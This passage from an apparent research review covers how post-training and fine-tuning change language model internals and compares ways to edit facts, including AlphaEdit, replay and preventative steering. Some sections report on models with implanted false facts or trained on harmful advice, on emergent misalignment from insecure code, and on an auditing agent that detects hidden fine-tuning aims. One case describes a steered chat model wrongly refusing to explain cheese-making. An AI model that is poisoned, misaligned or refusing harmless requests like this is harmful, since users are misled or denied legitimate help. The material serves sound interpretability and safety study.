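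Probes at the positions of the text worked almost equally well before and after post-training. At the position where the answer forms, probes trained on one version of a model worked much worse on the other. This happened even when the training used random labels and barely changed the answers. How much a model changes internally at that position is therefore a poor guide to how much its judgments have changed.

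This is the best evidence in the study that training can redirect a judgment without rebuilding the representation of the text. But the training used LoRA instead of updating all the weights, and the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen in the official OLMo 2 model.

### Features that only the chat model has

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using crosscoders, which can reveal changes that nobody had thought to probe for. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents. In the standard version, 3,176 latents were classed as new in the chat model, 1,437 as specific to the base model and 53,569 as shared. With the corrected BatchTopK method, the counts were 134, 5 and 62,373 respectively. The remaining latents fell between these categories.

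The correction had a similar effect on other pairs of models. The percentages below give the share of supposedly new latents that were substantially present in the earlier model.

| Models compared | New latents, standard method | New latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (67% false) | 134 (1% false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (50% false) | 97 (13% false) |
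| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (58% false) | 17 (12% false) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 (96% false) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 (98% false) | 0 |

BatchTopK classed far fewer latents as new, but it was better at finding real differences. Minder and colleagues applied a strict version of their scaling check to the 3,176 latents with the largest norm difference in each Gemma crosscoder. With BatchTopK, 301 passed, compared with 13 for the standard method.

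Post-training can also change shared latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions in the two models (an angle of less than about 26 degrees). The other 39%, or roughly 24,000, may represent concepts whose directions changed more during post-training, but an imprecise dictionary could produce the same result. Some concepts kept their direction but were used differently. In the standard crosscoder, 109 base-only latents were each paired with a chat-only latent that had nearly the same direction, and about 60% of these pairs were active mainly on different inputs.

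The new latents concerned the behaviour of an assistant. Some activated on requests for harmful instructions, on stereotypes or on false statements by the user. One activated much more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?". Strengthening the latent for harmful requests made the chat model refuse at first to explain how to make cheese, although it then gave some general information.

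To measure how much these latents mattered, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 selected BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the less specific half closed 6%. The whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap there, but only 59% over full responses, where the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap as the dictionary did, so the list of new latents is incomplete.

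About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at these markers alone brought the predictions about as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific latents did. Laubrock cites a similar result from a 2026 study by Loos and Eberle, in which fine-tuned behaviour transferred between models mainly through the positions of the system prompt and such markers. Laubrock's own prompts had no markers, but the change still appeared at the positions after the text. The important positions may therefore be those where the prompt sets the task, whether or not they contain special markers.

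Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active on different inputs. The latent for false statements by the user, for instance, might be an existing representation of falsehood that the chat model uses in conversation. The 134 features are therefore ones whose use differs sharply between the models, and they may not all be concepts that post-training created.

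### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Models fine-tuned on one narrow subject show a different kind of change. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models from before and after such fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the samples. The average differences contained clearly readable traces of the fine-tuning, even though the web text had nothing to do with it.

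The difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning often revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers translated this difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to that subject, depending on the model. They also magnified the difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations. After this change, a model trained on false claims about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something like a cake recipe.

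The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, including 20 with implanted false facts and six trained on harmful advice. An AI agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but without the results did so in 39% of cases.

The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much overall that replacing activations along other directions also harmed its predictions.

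Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents made a clear difference, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the aim. The mixing also weakened belief in the false facts, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Slocum and colleagues had already trained their large models on such an equal mixture.

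Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, probably because its data cover so many subjects. Findings from narrowly fine-tuned models, including several on implanted falsehoods and misalignment, may therefore not apply to full post-training.

### How much the measure decides

The authorship results resemble the controlled experiments, in which small transformers stopped using deleted rules long before they lost the representations behind them. Post-training may end before a similar loss becomes visible. Released models cannot be used to test this because each comes with only one training history.

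The choice of measure also makes the representations look more stable than they are. Laubrock trained authorship probes on one checkpoint and applied them to the other. At the positions of the text, *d′* fell by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. But 89% of the probe scores for textbook summaries and 67% of those for newspaper segments were already at their maximum, so a moderate loss of information might not have lowered them. Scores for the chat messages had more room to fall, but the largest loss there was still only 0.16.

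A probe can also keep working when much of the rest of the representation changes. In the Gemma 3 models, the authorship probes transferred well, yet the median CKA between base and post-trained representations of the same texts was only 0.80 to 0.83, and the lowest value was 0.42. CKA stayed above 0.97 in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, although using only 238 texts with about 4,000 dimensions inflates such values. Post-training may have changed how Gemma 3 represents other properties of the texts but not authorship, as one might expect if the training data included no questions about authorship.

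None of these measures would detect a change that adds the same vector to every representation. The distortion score *R* would stay at 0 and CKA at 1, and Laubrock's transferred probes would miss the shift because the data from each checkpoint were standardised separately. Yet a shift of this kind was enough to reveal what the narrowly fine-tuned models had learned.

The evidence for a change in readout is therefore strongest where it doesn't depend on probes, as in the state-swapping experiment on authorship in OLMo 2. For negation, the same method showed a change in OLMo 2's representation itself. To find which training data cause that change, researchers could repeat the model's supervised fine-tuning without the true-or-false questions and test each checkpoint with a probe trained on both plain and negated statements.

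## Methods that limit or direct what an update changes

A developer who corrects a model wants the correction to reach the facts that depend on it without damaging unrelated facts and abilities or turning up in unrelated answers. The developer can protect existing knowledge by checking for contradictions beforehand or training only little-used neurons, and can direct the correction with intermediate rules or coherent-story framing. Most other methods alter the gradient or the weight update itself, and the toy case of Pluto and Neptune helps show what each can achieve.

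### Penalties on changing the weights

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which became the classic method of protection. If *θ*\* are the weights after the old task, training on the new task minimises

*L*(*θ*) = *L*ₙₑ𝓌(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)².

*F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the network's predictions on the old data would change if weight *i* moved, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds *λF*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*) to the gradient, which pulls each weight back toward its old value *θ*ᵢ\*, more strongly for weights the old task relied on. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and the new loss alone, ½(*θ* − 1)², would move it to 1. With the penalty, it stops at 1/(1 + *λF*), which is 0.91 if *λF* = 0.1 but only 0.1 if *λF* = 9.

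Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled differently for each task, and on a series of Atari games. These tasks had different inputs, so a single set of weights could suit all of them. When a fact is replaced, however, the same question has both an old and a new answer. If the old data include the old answer about Pluto, the weights behind that answer get a high *F*, and the penalty hinders the correction. Leaving Pluto out of the old data helps only if the answers about the other planets do not depend on the same weights.

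The simpler pull of Luo and colleagues, which treats all weight matrices alike, preserved the representations of deleted rules without delaying the rules' suppression. This was possible because the new behaviour needed only a small change in the weights. The network made that change long before the pull could take full effect, and the fine-tuning gradient then maintained it. The strongest pull left the use of deleted rules only slightly higher, and the weakest only postponed the loss of the representations. In this experiment, protecting the old concepts hardly affected the new behaviour, but the deleted rules were only suppressed. A developer who corrected an outdated fact this way might get the new answer while the network's arrangement of concepts stayed the same.

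### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, so the gradient depends on the errors on both. Suppose Pluto's representation is (1, 0, 0), Neptune's is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and Mars's is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A readout of (1, 1/3, 1/3) gives all three a score of 1. Training only on a new score of 0 for Pluto changes the readout to (0, 1/3, 1/3), which lowers the scores of Neptune and Mars to 0.2. If the training data also include Neptune with its old score, the readout ends at (0, 5/3, 1/3). Neptune's score is then 1 again, but Mars's is still 0.2 because Pluto and Neptune both have 0 in the third coordinate, so training on them doesn't change the third weight.

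Replay therefore has to cover everything that overlaps with the new fact. In 2022, Rajat Saxena, Justin Shobe and Bruce McNaughton introduced similarity-weighted interleaved learning, which replays mainly those old items whose representations resemble the new one. Their image classifiers learned new classes about as accurately as with full replay, using far fewer old examples. These tests did not examine what happens when new data replaces an old answer, because adding a class leaves the labels of old images unchanged.

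Replay is less effective for facts in a crowded network, such as the biography network of Zucchet and colleagues, where it did not prevent the initial collapse. Replay can also work against a correction, because the old texts most similar to the new fact are the most likely to state the old answer or something that follows from it. For example, a rule that selects old texts by similarity would choose a list of the nine planets among the first to replay alongside news of Pluto's reclassification.

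### Keeping an edit away from known facts

MEMIT, the batch editing method, balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced this compromise with a constraint. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix *K*₀ and calculated the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ. They discarded every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and used the remaining ones, the columns of *Û*, to form the projection *P* = *ÛÛ*ᵀ. Multiplying a key by *P* removes everything along the directions that the sampled keys use. An update of the form Δ*P* therefore gives

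(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀ + Δ*PK*₀ ≈ *WK*₀.

The layer's outputs for the sampled keys stay almost the same, whatever Δ is. They can change slightly because, in practice, some of the remaining eigenvalues are small but not zero.

The output for any other key *k* changes by Δ*Pk*. AlphaEdit chooses the update that minimises the squared error on the new fact plus the squared size of the update. For a single edit with key *k*ₑ and target value *v*ₑ, this gives

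Δ*Pk* = (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ) · (*k*ₑᵀ*Pk*) / (1 + *k*ₑᵀ*Pk*ₑ).

Suppose the sampled keys use only the first two of three coordinates, so that *P* keeps only the third, and the edited subject has the key (0.6, 0, 0.8). A sampled key (1, 0, 0) overlaps with it by 0.6, but the output for that key does not change. A key outside the sampled directions, (0, 0.6, 0.8), overlaps by 0.64, and its output changes exactly as the edited subject's does because the two keys have the same third coordinate. The protection would also prevent the edit from having any effect if the edited subject's key lay within the sampled directions, because *Pk*ₑ would then be zero.

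After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The advantage was much smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT reached 98.6%. For similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the true answer in Llama 3 was still more probable in 67.9% of cases, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% before editing. The drop from 89.5% shows that keeping outputs fixed for a sample of keys does not protect every other fact.

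Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and tried the method on other models. On Qwen2.5 3B, 99.8% of edits succeeded and the score for similar subjects dropped by only four points. On Gemma 2 2B, only 45% of edits succeeded, which is no better than guessing between the two answers. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step after Gemma's feed-forward layers, which rescales the edit in a way the formula does not account for. The method also failed on Phi-3, but that result is less informative because the unedited model already scored close to 50% on every measure, as if the test could not detect its preferences.

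They also continued to 10,000 edits, well beyond the 3,000 in the original work. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

Suresh and Hariharan conclude that the protection breaks down at around 5,000 edits, but GPT-J's recovery to an average of 97.8% at 10,000 edits casts doubt on that threshold. If the facts in the 5,000-edit test were the first half of the 10,000, GPT-J must have had at least 95% of them right at the end. AlphaEdit penalises changes to earlier edits but cannot restore lost ones, so a faulty measurement at 5,000 edits seems more likely than a real collapse and recovery. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact.

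The evidence that editing damaged Llama 3 8B is stronger, because the damage also appears in tests unrelated to the edits. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to tell requests it should refuse from harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

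Comparing the probabilities of two answers can also miss damage to a model's ability to write coherent text. After 2,000 edits, the models in the reproduction wrote incoherently even though nearly all of their edits counted as successful. Part of the cause was the text-generation code released with AlphaEdit, which also produced poor text from unedited models. Suresh and Hariharan replaced that code, which brought the unedited models, but not the edited ones, close to their published scores. They could not determine whether the rest of the problem came from the software or from the edits.

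### Limiting the spread of a surprising word

Sun and colleagues developed two remedies for priming, in which a surprising word from one training text appears in unrelated answers. The first is to rewrite the text so that explanations lead up to the surprising word. For example, a text that links joy with vermilion could first describe joy as a warm feeling, then connect warmth with bright reds, and finally name vermilion.

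This rewriting hardly changes the first gradient on the keyword's score, which is −0.99999 when the keyword's probability is 0.00001 and −0.9 when it is 0.1. But training then has to raise that score by less, and the rest of the surprise is in the explanations instead.

Sun and colleagues tested the rewriting on the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, 48 in all. The median reduction in priming was 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, and the models still learned the original texts. Choosing the worst cases exaggerates these figures somewhat, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. But the rewriting also reduced priming more than simple paraphrasing or adding the text's logical consequences to the training data did. The method requires someone, or another model, to find the surprising words and write the explanations.

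The other remedy discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, left memorisation largely intact and did not worsen predictions of Wikipedia text. Discarding only 4% had a mild effect. Sun and colleagues found this method by accident. They had expected the largest changes to contain most of what the model learned, and keeping only the top 15% preserved both memorisation and priming. But priming fell when they kept only the changes between the 70th and 85th percentiles.

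The same 8% also worked in Gemma and Llama, so the result probably does not depend on a peculiarity of PaLM 2. Sun and colleagues cannot explain why it works. Setting some coordinates of the update to zero changes its direction as well as its length, so it is not the same as lowering the learning rate. It may work because the largest changes affect weights that many inputs share, while the new text can still be learned through many small changes to more specific weights. Comparing how strongly unrelated inputs activate the two groups of weights would test this.

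Neither remedy has yet been shown to teach a model a new fact thoroughly. The memorisation score measures only how probable the keyword is in its own text, so a model could score well by reciting one sentence. If discarding the largest changes isolates the new fact from everything else the model has learned, it would reduce priming but also prevent the fact from affecting the model's other outputs.

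### Removing or supplying a direction during training

Two further methods change the activations during fine-tuning and leave the training data as they are. Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It starts with a unit vector *u* for an unwanted concept, found for example with a sparse autoencoder. During training, the network replaces an activation *h* with *h̃* = *h* − (*h·u*)*u*, and after training the developer removes this step. The update to the readout in the toy network becomes

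*w* ← *w* − *η*(*w·h̃* − *y*)*h̃*.

Because *h̃* has no component along *u*, training cannot change how the readout responds to *u*. The gradient that reaches the earlier layers through *h̃* also has no component along *u*, so it does not push those layers to make the concept stronger or weaker. Fine-tuning has to fit the data by other means. Casademunt and colleagues applied the method to emergent misalignment from insecure code and reported a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers without a loss of performance on the training task.

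The method is better suited to preventing an unwanted by-product of training than to correcting a concept. Suppose Pluto's score of 1 comes entirely from its component along a "planet" direction, and a developer removes that direction while training the network to give Pluto a score of 0. Removing the direction already makes the score 0, so there is no error and the network learns nothing. When the developer restores the direction, Pluto scores 1 again.

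In preventative steering, the developer adds a multiple of a persona vector, *αv*, to a model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. The vector *v* is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows an unwanted trait and when it does not. Because this supplies the unwanted direction during training, the model doesn't have to shift along it to fit the data, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

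In the toy network, the score during training is *w·h* + *αw·v*. If the data require a score of 3 and the network gives 1 without steering, a steering term of 2 removes the error, and the gradient is zero. Without steering, training would have changed the weights to supply the missing 2, and that change would have persisted. This may also explain why the role-play prompts used by Slocum and colleagues did not implant false claims.

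Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, reported that preventative steering limited unwanted changes in a model's character with little loss of general knowledge. In a factual update, however, the vector added during training may supply part of what the model should learn. If the vector made the corrected answers more probable as well as the unwanted trait, some of the correction would disappear when the developer removed it. After removing the vector, the developer would therefore have to test the new fact and its consequences as well as the trait.

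### Twenty facts in a row

Researchers have tested most of these methods separately and on different models, so their scores are hard to compare. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training the same model on the same facts. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. Most of the facts conflicted with general knowledge. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

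In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on a fact stated in two formats. In another, it trained on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and answers, consequences, and contrasts with the usual rule. The researchers then asked the model new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

Models trained on repeated statements could often state a fact without being able to apply it. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower when an answer had to reach the right conclusion than when it only had to contain the fact. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Even without worked applications, training on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts reduced the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. Training eight times as long on the repeated statements did not consistently help.

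O'Neill and colleagues also tested distillation, in which the model learns to match the answers of a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. In off-policy distillation, the copy writes the answers in advance. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers, and the copy supplies its probabilities for each next token. The table gives the percentage of questions about the first 19 facts that the model answered correctly after learning the twentieth.

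| Training used for every fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward divergence | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse divergence | 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

The two divergences measure the mismatch between the model and the copy in different ways. The contrast was similar for a second set of facts, with 3% for repeated statements and 37% for varied examples.

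A fact's survival depended on how the model learned later facts. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, using either method at each stage, and repeated this for 24 starting facts. Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised accuracy on the first by about 38 points. Teaching the first fact with varied examples made no clear difference. A developer therefore cannot make a correction last just by teaching it well, because its survival depends on the updates that follow.

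O-LoRA is meant to keep successive LoRA updates separate by penalising overlap between their input directions, but it made little difference to accuracy. The penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. Accuracy on questions that required applying or combining earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. The overlap was already small without the penalty. Updates with perpendicular input directions can also still interfere, because the activations for a single question may have components along both directions.

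In 54 cases, the model had trained on repeated statements and failed every question about a fact, but the fact's statement kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained during training. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact. The lost facts therefore look more suppressed than erased, but training on twenty similar sentences might make any sentence of that kind more probable. Measuring the same gain for invented facts that the model never learned would show how much of the retained gain is specific to the facts it did learn.

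Even with varied examples, accuracy on a set of 100 general tasks fell from 81% to 62% after training on twenty facts. The comparison with repeated statements is also not fully controlled. Repeated statements changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples did, so some of the benefit of varied examples may come from smaller updates.

Although the experiment includes conflicting facts, it gives limited evidence about how new facts replace old ones. The Zorvathine fact contradicts a rule about metals, but the model had no earlier answer about Zorvathine to replace. The retention scores also exclude the questions that contrasted a fact with the usual belief. O'Neill and colleagues did not include replay, elastic weight consolidation or targeted editing, so the ranking does not show how those methods would compare.

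### When protection blocks a correction

Elastic weight consolidation, replay and AlphaEdit all need a sample of what the model should keep, and a correction makes part of that sample wrong. If the sampled Wikipedia facts include the number of planets, AlphaEdit holds the edited layer's output for that fact almost fixed while it changes Pluto's classification. Replay preserves the old count by training the model again on texts that list nine planets. The model can then give the right answer about Pluto and the old answer about the number of planets, as expected from suppression or local overwriting.

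Slocum and colleagues found that models edited with AlphaEdit largely failed to use the new claims in tasks that depended on them, which fits this account. The projection *P* may not be the cause, because ROME and MEMIT don't use it and also do poorly on the consequences of an edit. Researchers could check by making the same edits with and without *P*, then testing both the facts that should change and those that should not. The ripple tests of Cohen and colleagues already include both kinds of question.

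The conflict between protection and thoroughness varies by method. In an experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, varied examples improved both the use of new facts and the survival of earlier ones, though general abilities still declined. The obvious remedy for methods that rely on a protected sample is to first remove from it everything that depends on the correction. This is feasible for Pluto, where a developer can list most of the consequences. But as Hase and colleagues argue, many corrections do not determine what else should change, so nobody can say which facts to leave unprotected.
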